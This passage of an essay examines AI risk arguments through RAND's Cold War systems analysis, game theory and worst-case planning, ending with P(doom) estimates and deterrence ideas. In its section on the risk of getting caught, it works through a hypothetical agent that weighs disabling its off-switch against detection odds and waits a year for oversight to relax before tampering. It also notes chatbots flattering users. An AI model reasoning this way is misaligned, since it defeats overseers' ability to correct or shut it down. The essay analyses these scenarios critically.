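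The test has to be applied to a particular conclusion, because a map that is good enough for a driver may be useless to a forester. It often also requires an estimate of how large the omitted feature is, since a small one may make no difference. Someone who says only that the optimizer model is too abstract has specified neither the conclusion nor the size. The Air Force officers who rejected RAND's first big study made more specific objections.

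### The bomber study

In its early years RAND hoped to build a complete "science of warfare" (Hounshell 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). Its main tool was systems analysis, which compared whole combinations of weapons, bases and tactics by calculation. Edwin Paxson led the first large attempt, which Snow dates to 1947–1950. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike, and Paxson's team looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage for a fixed budget.

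Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, describes how the team ran more than 400,000 configurations through hundreds of equations, simulating an air battle at each encounter with the enemy. Its answer was to overwhelm Soviet defenses by filling the sky with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without bombs. Losses would be high, but enough bombs would reach their targets.

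The Air Force was furious. Many of its leaders had been pilots, and the calculation gave aircrew lives a weight of zero, apparently because nobody knew how to put a number on them. It also favored old-fashioned planes over the new jets the generals wanted.

Whether counting the crews would have changed the recommendation depends on how the value placed on a life compares with the cost of saving one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slow fleet costs $1 billion and loses 3,000 airmen, while a fast fleet does the same damage for $1.06 billion and loses 1,000. A model that counts only dollars favors the slow fleet. The fast one saves 2,000 men for an extra $60 million, so it is the better choice for anyone who values a life at more than $30,000.

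*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL), Part II* (Banzhaf 2020) quotes a 1950 memo in which the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer supposed that training a replacement for a lost airman cost $10,000. If the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 worth of machines than lose the man, then his life was worth more than his training. Hirshleifer wanted planners to value each man at the most they would give up to save him, "cold-blooded as it may sound." Other RAND economists thought analysts should not try to set such a price. They preferred to show the generals a range of plans, from cheap and deadly to expensive and safer, and let them choose.

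Any choice from that range still implies a price for crews' lives. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former Air Force pilot, calculated some of these prices from past Air Force decisions. As Conversable Economist's *the origins of the value of a statistical life concept* (2014) recounts, the instructions on when pilots should eject and when they should try to save the plane implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000. The decision to build an escape capsule for the B-58 bomber implied at least $1.17 million, and perhaps $9 million. These figures are later and concern different planes, but they show that the Air Force valued its crews' lives at well above zero.

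Banzhaf blames the choice of propeller planes on the zero value given to crews' lives, but two other assumptions also favored those planes. Paxson's team assumed a single strike, so a crew that got home had no further missions to fly. They also restricted the bombers to North American bases, although the Air Force planned to refuel at bases closer to the Soviet Union. It is hard to say how much difference counting the crews would have made by itself. The team had also built alternative versions of the model. One minimized the tonnage of aircraft lost, which may be why Snow reports that the analysts ranked options by damage to aircraft. Another minimized lives lost for a given amount of damage, but the team left deaths out of its recommendation.

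Some of the study's faults had nothing to do with abstraction. Its simulated air battles predicted that 60% of attacks would bring down a plane, when experience in the Second World War suggested about 2%. A more detailed model that used the same figure would still have been wrong. Sources disagree about how the study treated the shortage of fissile material for bombs. Hounshell says that the study ignored it. According to Banzhaf, the team included it as a fixed limit, and Hirshleifer complained that this was the mistake. The country could buy more fissile material over several years, but the model combined a large budget with a fixed number of bombs, which left little to buy except decoys. If Banzhaf is right, the model would have been better without the limit.

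Edward Barlow, who ran RAND's next large study, drew a more general lesson in 1950. He wrote that the great danger of systems analysis was that things the analysts could not yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration." Analysts can justify leaving something out because it makes little difference, but not because it is hard to measure. The written analysis looks the same in either case.

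### The air-base study

RAND's immediate correction was a narrower study by Paxson's assistant Edward Quade, which compared types of bomber, used the Air Force's own attack plan and allowed for more than one strike. Albert Wohlstetter made the more famous correction. He asked where the bombers should be based and considered that the enemy might attack them there.

The Air Force had planned to move most of its medium bombers to overseas bases once a war began. The most forward of those bases were 200 to 1,500 nautical miles from their Soviet targets, while bases in the United States were at least 3,300 miles away, and greater distance made a bomber force more expensive and less effective. But the forward bases were also within closer reach of Soviet bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four basing arrangements on the assumption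 that the Soviet Union would be attacking American airfields throughout the campaign.

The study predicted that most of the force would suffer serious damage on the ground under the original plan, which the Air Force was already revising by the time the study came out. That plan could do less harm to the enemy than any of the alternatives. Keeping the bombers at home and refueling them in the air would protect them, but it would cost so much that the country could afford far fewer. The best arrangement was to base the bombers in the United States and have them land overseas only briefly to refuel. Including the bombers' vulnerability on the ground, which had been left out, reversed the case for basing them close to the target.

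The Air Force didn't welcome this study either. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* says that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, resisted because he feared losing control over them. Wohlstetter went over his head to the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted the recommendations. So hostility from people with experience is a good reason to look for an omission, like the one the pilots found in Paxson's study, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

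Different omitted features can also push a model's answer in opposite directions. An earlier paper, *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952), pointed out that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. Most of RAND's formal analyses had left out the timing of a campaign, although the Air Force cared about it a great deal. Timing favored the overseas bases, while Soviet attacks favored the American ones, so a critic who added only one of these to the model could have gotten either answer, depending on which one they added.

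Wohlstetter did not credit abstract models with his study's success. He later wrote in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968) that studies of this kind had made "little or no use of game theory." Some of the equations could be solved on a slide rule, and they were useful only because of a great deal of dull work on what planes, fuel and concrete could do. But he had defended formal analysis on one point in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), where he told an audience that people who decide without a model also make arbitrary assumptions, and that writing the assumptions down makes the omissions "a little more open to scrutiny." The bomber study supports this point, since officers could object to the zero only because it was there in the calculation.

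### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory at RAND also left out something about the players, and two RAND mathematicians tested the theory on real ones. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game soon known as the prisoner's dilemma and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist who was about to join Hirshleifer in the argument over crew lives, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department. In each round both men chose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs in cents, Alchian's first, and the number of rounds that ended each way, as Flood later reported them in *Some Experimental Games*.

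| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½ and 1 (60 rounds) | −1 and 2 (8 rounds) |
| Alchian defects | 1 and −1 (18 rounds) | 0 and ½ (14 rounds) |

Each man earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. In theory, repeating the game doesn't change this. Both should defect in the last round, because there is no later round to affect. But then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the beginning. Theory therefore predicted a hundred rounds of mutual defection, but both men defected in only 14. Alchian cooperated 68 times and finished with 40 cents, when a hundred mutual defections would have left him with nothing. Williams cooperated 78 times and earned 65 cents instead of 50.

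The mathematician John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium was being tested, objected that the men had played one long game, in which each could reward or punish the other, rather than a hundred separate ones. He noted that mutual cooperation, backed by a threat to defect forever after a betrayal, comes very close to an equilibrium in the long game. He was also struck by how much money the players had wasted: "One would have thought them more rational."

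The experiment involved only one pair of colleagues playing for pennies, so it is weak evidence about people in general, and weaker still about governments. A defender of the theory could also say that the players cared about something besides the pennies, such as fairness, since Williams got twice as much as Alchian when both cooperated. But an analyst who predicted their behavior from the payoffs would have been wrong in most rounds, even though both players were experts who knew the mathematics. The experiment counts against the model as a description of people, but a machine that engineers built to maximize its winnings might follow the theory more closely than Alchian and Williams did, so the arguments about AI need separate treatment.

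### What the maximizer leaves out

The short argument from a maximizer to a catastrophe omits at least these features of real AI systems and the world around them:

- How training forms goals. The argument starts with an agent that already has a utility function. Developers don't write one into a language model. They adjust an enormous number of internal settings until its behavior scores well, and it is hard to tell what goals, if any, have formed.
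- Limits on computation. An agent that always picks the best option has to find it first. Wohlstetter mentioned a RAND colleague's example of a planner with four to the tenth power alternatives, about a million. Raise four to the thirtieth power instead and there are more than a billion billion.
- Institutions, such as companies, courts and regulators, which decide what an AI system may control and can take that control away.
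- Other actors with their own aims, including other AI systems.
- Delay. Building a factory, running an experiment or winning someone's trust takes time.

Expected utility theory can represent police, rivals and slow builders. An agent can include them among the possible states of the world, and a competent one would. The AI risk arguments leave them out, or assume that a sufficiently capable agent could overcome them.

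The economist Robin Hanson objected to this way of reasoning in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones very quickly, in one place, before the rest of the world could respond. In his post *Test Near, Apply Far*, Hanson answered that abstractions are too easy to invent. He argued that people should first check whether a new one helps explain familiar things, where evidence is plentiful, and only then apply it to things nobody has seen. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Economists had tested their ideas about growth and innovation on many cases, but Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds had no comparable record.

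Yudkowsky replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions* that several abstractions can fit the familiar cases equally well and still disagree about the unfamiliar one. All the evidence about economic growth comes from a world in which human brains did the research and stayed much the same. A trend from that world is not enough to predict what happens when the researchers themselves are getting faster and smarter, so someone has to examine its causes. He also accused Hanson of the same fault. Hanson's models treated AIs as black boxes, much like human workers but cheaper and more numerous, and left out what would happen when somebody changed their designs.

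Hanson was used to this complaint, because people often make it about economists. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* he wrote that any usable model has to neglect nearly everything, and that the important question is which omissions would mislead us most. He and Yudkowsky more or less agreed on this test but disagreed about its result. Hanson's rule is a sensible way to decide how much confidence to place in an idea, but it can't show that an untested idea is false. Yudkowsky was right that a well-tested trend can break when its causes change, but this gives no reason to prefer any particular account of what comes next.

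Some parts of the case for AI risk also meet the rule better than others. There is a lot of nearby evidence that people with different aims want money and influence, which supports something like instrumental convergence. But in 2008 there was almost no such evidence about machines that redesign themselves.

By 2025 there was much more evidence to consider, and Clara Collier thought Yudkowsky had not considered it carefully enough. In *More Was Possible*, she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him. Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, called their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence." In 2006 Yudkowsky had assumed that programmers would craft an AI by hand, and that its values would change beyond recognition as it improved itself. In the book, developers grow an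 AI through training, and its values come out alien because nobody can specify them. The book restores the first item on the list above to the argument but reaches the same conclusion.

That might mean that the conclusion is robust, since a conclusion can be right even when one argument for it fails. But its defenders then have to show that another argument supports it. Collier points out that training could just as well count against the book's conclusion, since today's systems learn from human writing and pick up human ways of thinking. When they have behaved badly, the reasons have been fairly easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that what holds for weak systems may fail for much stronger ones. Collier accepts that today's safety techniques may fail in this way, but thinks this reply leaves Yudkowsky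 and Soares using current AI as evidence of danger while denying that anyone can learn from it how to avoid the danger.

Collier's other main objection is to the book's claim that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence and so can't learn from its mistakes. This claim seems to require a sudden jump in ability, but Collier notes that the book mentions such a jump in only two sentences of its introduction and never defends it. If AI improves steadily, even if quickly, people will see weaker systems fail before they face stronger ones. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depend on a jump.

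The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on the institutions and delays that the model omits. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a product and from getting people to reorganize their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar from AI. They also think an organization would require a system to do well on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, so a machine that pursued its goal recklessly would fail early and not be given the larger tasks.

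This is the strongest part of their case against the paperclip story, in which a machine gains control of the world's factories without anyone having tested it in one. The argument is weaker against a machine that can tell a small test from a large opportunity and behaves differently in each. Slow adoption mostly limits what people do with AI, and would limit an AI acting on its own only to the extent that the AI needed people to adopt it.

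### Restoring the risk of getting caught

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one omitted feature. Suppose, as in Omohundro's chess robot example, that an agent has a task to complete and people may switch it off before it finishes. It succeeds with probability 0.90 if it leaves the off-switch alone and 0.99 if it disables the switch. If success has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, these probabilities are also the expected utilities, so a maximizer disables the switch.

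If there is also a 15% chance that somebody notices the tampering and stops the agent for good, disabling the switch gives the agent a 0.85 × 0.99 ≈ 0.84 probability of success. That is lower than the 0.90 it gets by leaving the switch alone, so the same maximizer no longer disables it.

The two options are equally good when the chance of getting caught, c, satisfies

$$(1 - c) \times 0.99 = 0.90$$

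which gives c = 1/11, or about 9%. The number has a simple meaning. If the switch is the only reason that 0.90 is lower than 0.99, then people switch off a well-behaved agent one time in eleven. The agent is comparing that risk with the risk that they catch it, and it tampers when the second is smaller. So people can discourage tampering by watching more closely, and also by switching off well-behaved agents less often.

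The missing feature changes a prediction about what this agent will do, but the agent still has a reason to disable the switch if it can get away with it. Suppose it expects the chance of getting caught to fall from 15% to 5% in a year, when it will have more access and its overseers will have relaxed. Tampering would then be worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If there is still enough to gain by then, the agent would leave the switch alone for a year, during which observers would see no tampering, and then disable it.

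Defenders of the optimizer model can reply that several items on the list would matter less for a far more capable agent, which would hide its tampering better, talk its way past institutions and find shortcuts around delays. Limits on computation would always remain, because the number of options grows faster than any computer's ability to search them, but the agent only needs a plan its opponents can't stop, even if it isn't the best one.

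The strength of this reply depends on the opponents. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected each new generation of American bombers to be better than the last, but found that the cost of reaching a distant target would not fall substantially, because a rational enemy would improve its defenses too. If overseers have AI systems nearly as capable as the one they are watching, the chance of catching it need not fall as AI gets better. The reply works best for a single agent that is far ahead of everyone else, which is why Hanson and Yudkowsky spent so much of their debate on whether there would be one. Some delays are also physical, so a brilliant agent may need fewer experiments but would still have to wait for concrete to set.

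Of the model's omissions, training is the hardest to justify by appealing to greater capability. A more capable agent is better at getting what it wants, but training strongly influences what it wants. In the example, the utility of 0 for getting switched off was an assumption about the agent's goals. Suppose that training had instead produced an agent that gives a utility of 1 to any outcome in which people freely decide to switch it off. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of 1/11 × 1 + 10/11 × 0.99, or about 0.991. Disabling it has an expected utility of at most 0.99, even if nobody could ever catch the agent, so tampering would not be worthwhile however capable the agent was. These goals are still flawed, because the agent would get slightly more utility by persuading people to switch it off.

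## Worst-case reasoning and its several meanings

Whether the agent in that example tampers with its off-switch depends on goals that nobody can yet read off from its training. People who can't find out how dangerous something is often plan for the worst, and critics say that writers on AI risk took over this habit from the nuclear strategists. The complaint is hard to assess as it stands, because people use "worst-case reasoning" for at least four different things:

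- Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.
- Capability planning, which means preparing for what an opponent could do instead of what it intends.
- Expected-utility arguments in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else.
- Adversarial safety engineering, which assumes that someone is looking for a system's weakest point.

### One choice under different rules

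Suppose option A loses 10 for certain, like an insurance premium, while option B loses 500 with probability 1% and otherwise loses nothing. The numbers are utilities, so losing 500 is fifty times as bad as losing 10. The worst outcome is −10 under A and −500 under B, so someone who follows maximin picks A. B's expected utility is 0.01 × (−500) = −5, which is better than −10, so a maximizer picks B. If the possible loss rises to 5,000, B's expected utility falls to −50 and both pick A.

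| B's possible loss | Probability | B's expected utility | Choice under maximin | Choice under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | −5 | A | B |
| 5,000 | 1% | −50 | A | A |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | −5 | A | B |
| 11 | 0.1% | −0.011 | A | B |

The maximin planner and the maximizer agree only when the loss is 5,000 and its probability is 1%, and even then for different reasons. The maximin planner ignores the probability and would pay 10 to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 11. The maximizer pays because the expected loss of 50 is more than 10, and would stop paying if the probability fell below 0.2%. So an expensive precaution alone doesn't show which rule its supporters are using.

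Maximin looks foolish in the last row, but it makes sense in the zero-sum games von Neumann first studied. An opponent in such a game who can decide whether B's loss happens will make it happen, so the 1% chance is irrelevant. The rule is much harder to justify when applied to the weather, or to a rival who also wants to avoid a war.

A capability planner also ignores the 1% if it is somebody's guess about the enemy's mood, since moods can change faster than arsenals. But the method depends on an accurate estimate of the arsenal. If the enemy's forces could do no more than 8 units of damage, B would be the better choice.

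The safety engineer still uses a probability, but calculates it for an attacker who searches for weaknesses. If a warehouse has a hundred doors, one of them unlocked, and a break-in would cause a loss of 500, a passerby who tries one door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, for an expected loss of 5. A burglar with time to try thirty doors has a 30% chance, for an expected loss of 150. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reason this way in *Superintelligence Strategy* about cyberattacks on power grids and water systems, where an attacker needs one overlooked flaw and the defenders have to patch them all.

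This is ordinary practice for a warehouse because burglars exist. With an advanced AI, part of the dispute is whether it would try to escape its overseers. It would search for gaps in its safeguards if it wanted to escape, but not if it had better goals. Engineers who can't check an agent's goals have good reason to test the safeguards anyway, but their precaution isn't evidence that the agent wants to escape.

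### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, or soon would be. They had just gotten over a similar scare about bombers. At a 1955 air show the Soviets had made their bomber fleet look bigger than it was. The next year an American U-2 spy plane photographed the bombers at one Soviet base, and analysts estimated the total by assuming that other bases had bombers too. In fact, the entire fleet was at that base. In response to the supposed gap, the U.S. Air Force expanded its own fleet to a peak of more than 2,500 bombers. By 1960 more U-2 flights had shown there was no bomber gap.

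The missile scare followed the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. A month later a government panel under H. Rowan Gaither, who also chaired RAND's board, gave President Eisenhower an alarming report on Soviet missiles. In 1958 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Air Force estimates were higher still, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap. By September 1961, using photographs from the new CORONA satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, fewer than the United States had.

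Capability planning was partly to blame, because the early estimates described how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the latest figure was lower because it described what the Soviet Union would probably build, and critics attacked him for gambling on Soviet intentions. Wohlstetter's RAND work on air bases also made the estimates more frightening, because it made even a hundred missiles look like enough to disarm the United States.

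But the missile count came from intelligence agencies, not RAND. They had very few photographs of the Soviet Union, an enormous closed country whose leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile race, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, gave lower ones. None of this required game theory, and projecting a whole fleet from one airfield was a sampling error.

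The worst-case habit probably did more harm by making such errors hard to correct. In 1976 the CIA asked a panel of outside experts, Team B, to second-guess its estimates, partly because Wohlstetter had accused the agency of chronically underestimating Soviet strength. The estimates of the 1960s had in fact often been too low. But when Team B found no sign of a Soviet system for tracking submarines without using sound, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason for alarm and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

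Planning for the worst also had a better result: it led to forces that were harder to destroy. Suppose each side has 100 bombers on open airfields, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 of them. Each side then has a strong reason to strike first, and a stronger one if it suspects the other is thinking the same way. If 60 of the bombers would survive, a first strike gains much less, and a government that receives a warning can wait to see whether it is false, because the surviving bombers could still retaliate. Retaliation is Zagare's missing move. The United States made its missiles harder to destroy by putting them in underground silos and, from 1960, in submarines.

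Protection of this kind was worth having whether or not the missile gap was real, and it did little to threaten the Soviet Union. The same wasn't true of building more missiles, and historians often give the American lead as one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962. So the same fear led to one response that made war less tempting and another that helped bring about a crisis.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND analysts, want to apply the better half of that experience to AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they worry about a race toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people. A government that expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage may do something desperate. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that the country could ride out a crisis.

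### Which AI arguments start from the worst case

*The Problem*, an August 2025 introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not intervene. MIRI's research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. In a passage from their book that MIRI (2025) quotes in a fundraising appeal, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call extinction "the most direct extrapolation" from the evidence, but add that the situation is not hopeless because nobody has yet built the machine.

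This is a claim about what will probably happen, so it isn't worst-case reasoning. At a probability of 90%, option A is the better choice once B's possible loss exceeds about 11, so the stakes don't have to be astronomical. A critic has to show that the probability is too high by finding a weak step in the argument.

MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human ability, because computers that match people at a task usually go on to surpass them. An AI that can carry out long projects will have to pursue its aims persistently and find ways around obstacles. Training is likely to leave the AI with rough proxies for what its developers wanted, much as evolution left people with a taste for sugar that was useful before junk food existed. If such an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall would be. If the AI is far more capable than people, they won't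 be able to stop it.

Pessimistic choices at each step could still turn an estimate of this sort into a worst case without anyone intending it. If four steps must all hold and each has a probability of 97%, the conclusion has a probability of about 89%. At 80% each, it is about 41%, which would still be an appalling danger. The early missile estimates went wrong in a similar way when analysts assumed that Soviet factories would build as much as they could. The multiplication is only a rough check because the steps aren't independent. For example, an AI that is much more capable than people is also harder to stop. But the multiplication shows how confident we must be in each step before extinction becomes the default.

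Other writers argue from a modest probability and very large stakes. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he is no expert and had always worried more about climate change. But he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or one-thousandth of the world's population.

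The calculation depends on how much the work changes the probability of extinction, not on how high that probability is. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance might still doubt that a group of mathematicians could change it by a tenth of a percentage point. If they changed it by a millionth of that, the expected saving would be about eight lives, and they might do more good elsewhere. Research can also make things worse, such as by speeding up the technology. Expected-utility arguments are weakest when the probability is tiny and the imagined loss can be made ever larger to compensate, because they can then justify almost any policy. But a 0.1% chance isn't tiny in that sense, since homeowners insure against fire at roughly similar annual odds.

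RAND itself has published an explicit appeal to the worst case. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) want the American government to plan for a crisis caused by AI. They point out that presidents seldom choose their emergencies, citing George W. Bush, who had intended to reduce the country's commitments abroad before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Such planning doesn't require believing that the crisis is likely.

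People can forget this once they have a vivid scenario. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to a report that AI companies are rehearsing for the day after a catastrophic cyberattack, which they expect within six to twelve months. He traces the format to RAND, which ran "day after" exercises in the 1990s. In one exercise, published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson agrees that contingency planning is useful, but he objects that journalists and politicians treat the existence of a scenario as evidence for the threat in it, and that companies with something to sell can take advantage of that.

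In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further and calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. He regards global nuclear war as the template for them, and the only one that involved a real threat to human existence. His list of failed predictions deserves serious attention, but it simplifies the history a little. One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, which he contrasts with seven million deaths from Covid-19. The World Health Organization estimates nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic alone. Lewis also says that the question isn't whether the AI warnings are right, "since they are not," which assumes what he needed to show.

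A more specific objection concerns which worst case people imagine. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that comparing AI to a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. It suggests that a better comparison would be nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. This objection leaves open how bad the outcome could be, but it counts against plans that prepare for one sudden event and neglect slower ones.

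### Putting a number on catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. People call such figures "P(doom)," for the probability of doom. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

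Surveys give lower figures for a broader event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median answers were:

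| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extinction is one way at least a tenth of humanity could die, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than these estimates. Hubinger's figure for the next decade is therefore at least as high as the median expert's figure for the rest of the century under rapid progress.

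Discussion does not seem to bring the estimates together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group and a skeptical group looked for near-term questions whose answers would most change their minds. They began about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much toward the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one point. Their estimates were closer over a longer period. The skeptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

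The political scientist Seva Gunitsky thinks many of these numbers treat uncertainty as though it were risk. Risk means the distribution of outcomes is known, as with a lottery, while uncertainty means there are no cases to build one from. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) classes existential threats as uncertainty and says that percentages give "an illusion of precision."

A risk can sometimes be estimated reliably without any past cases. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. As Hendrycks and colleagues tell it, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the danger below that, so the test went ahead. Nobody had set off an atomic bomb before, but physicists had a well-tested theory of how nuclei react. People who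 estimate the risk from AI have neither a record of past cases nor a theory of that quality.

A Bayesian would reply that a probability measures someone's confidence and doesn't need a record of past cases. Gunitsky accepts this, as long as everyone understands that the percentages are subjective, and adds that even tiny odds would be worth discussing with so much at stake. The Bayesian can also say that someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide. When A costs 10 and B might lose 5,000, a maximizer who chooses B must think the probability of that loss is below 0.2%. It is better to state that estimate, because then others can dispute it.

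That is a good reply to people who want no numbers, but it doesn't supply the right number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a skeptical group's estimate was 0.1% and a worried group's was 25%. In the same choice, B's expected utility is −5 at the lower figure and −1,250 at the higher one. A policymaker who can't tell which group is right knows very little about what to do. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, made a related point in 1961. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that is half red and half black than from one whose mixture they don't know, and they have the same preference when betting on black. No single probability for the unknown urn explains both choices, since red and black would each have to be below 50%. People still disagree about whether this preference is a mistake or a sensible way to avoid the unknown.

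Lohn wants experts to report their ignorance separately. His example is a die with only three of its sides visible, one with a star and two blank. He calls the fraction of sides known to have a star Belief (one in six) and the fraction that could have one Plausibility (four in six). A single probability, such as one in three based on the visible sides alone, conceals how much information is missing.

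Two experts could both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, one because the evidence is complete and runs three to one against it, and the other because there is hardly any evidence and the little there is runs three to one against it. In Lohn's version of the second case, Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't determine whether to choose A or B. Multiplying the loss of 5,000 by Belief gives 5, which favors B, and multiplying it by Plausibility gives 4,985, which favors A. A policymaker who always used Plausibility would nearly be following maximin again.

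Some critics conclude that people shouldn't forecast such things at all. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this argument would rule out forecasting almost any invention before somebody knew how to make it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine," and within a day Leo Szilard had outlined the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Plenty of other predicted inventions never arrived, so the example shows only that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will soon find out how.

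Harford questions what the numbers are useful for. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners hadn't thought seriously about what form the computers would take, and demand was moving to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that learned the risk of an AI catastrophe was exactly 7% would still need to know how the catastrophe might happen before it could do anything useful.

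### When the precaution is also a gamble

Option A was an easy precaution to consider because its only downside was a fixed loss of 10. Real precautions usually carry other risks. In the 1940s some very intelligent people, including von Neumann, thought the United States should prevent a later nuclear war with the Soviet Union by starting one while it alone had the bomb, or while it was still far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention Bertrand Russell, who was ordinarily a pacifist. Historians disagree about whether he wanted to attack or only to threaten an attack.

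Suppose attacking now would do 40 units of harm and a later war would do 100. A maximizer should attack if the probability of a later war is above 40% and wait if it is below. Von Neumann was nearly certain of a later war, so this calculation favored attacking. Maximin favors attacking at any probability, but he didn't need it to reach that conclusion. The war he expected never came. This should worry people who think AI catastrophe is the default outcome, because near-certainty can justify almost anything that might prevent it. It doesn't show that they are wrong, and most of them recommend something much milder than a war. MIRI, for example, calls for countries to stop the race to superintelligence together.

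Maximin isn't even much help when the precaution is dangerous. Suppose a rival's AI project carries a 1% chance of losing 5,000 units of utility. Bombing its data center would reduce that chance to 0.2% but add a 1% chance of a war that loses 3,000. The worst outcome is −5,000 either way, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The expected utility of doing nothing is −50, and that of bombing is slightly better, at −10 − 30 = −40. If the chance of war is 2%, bombing comes to −70 and is clearly worse, so the decision depends on a difference of one percentage point in a probability that nobody can estimate to within ten points.

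*Superintelligence Strategy* is about this kind of choice. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* and say that AI, too, requires "thinking about the unthinkable." They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have reason to sabotage the project first. If every government knows this, none should start such a project. The possible attacks escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. The paper says this situation already exists and recommends managing it carefully.

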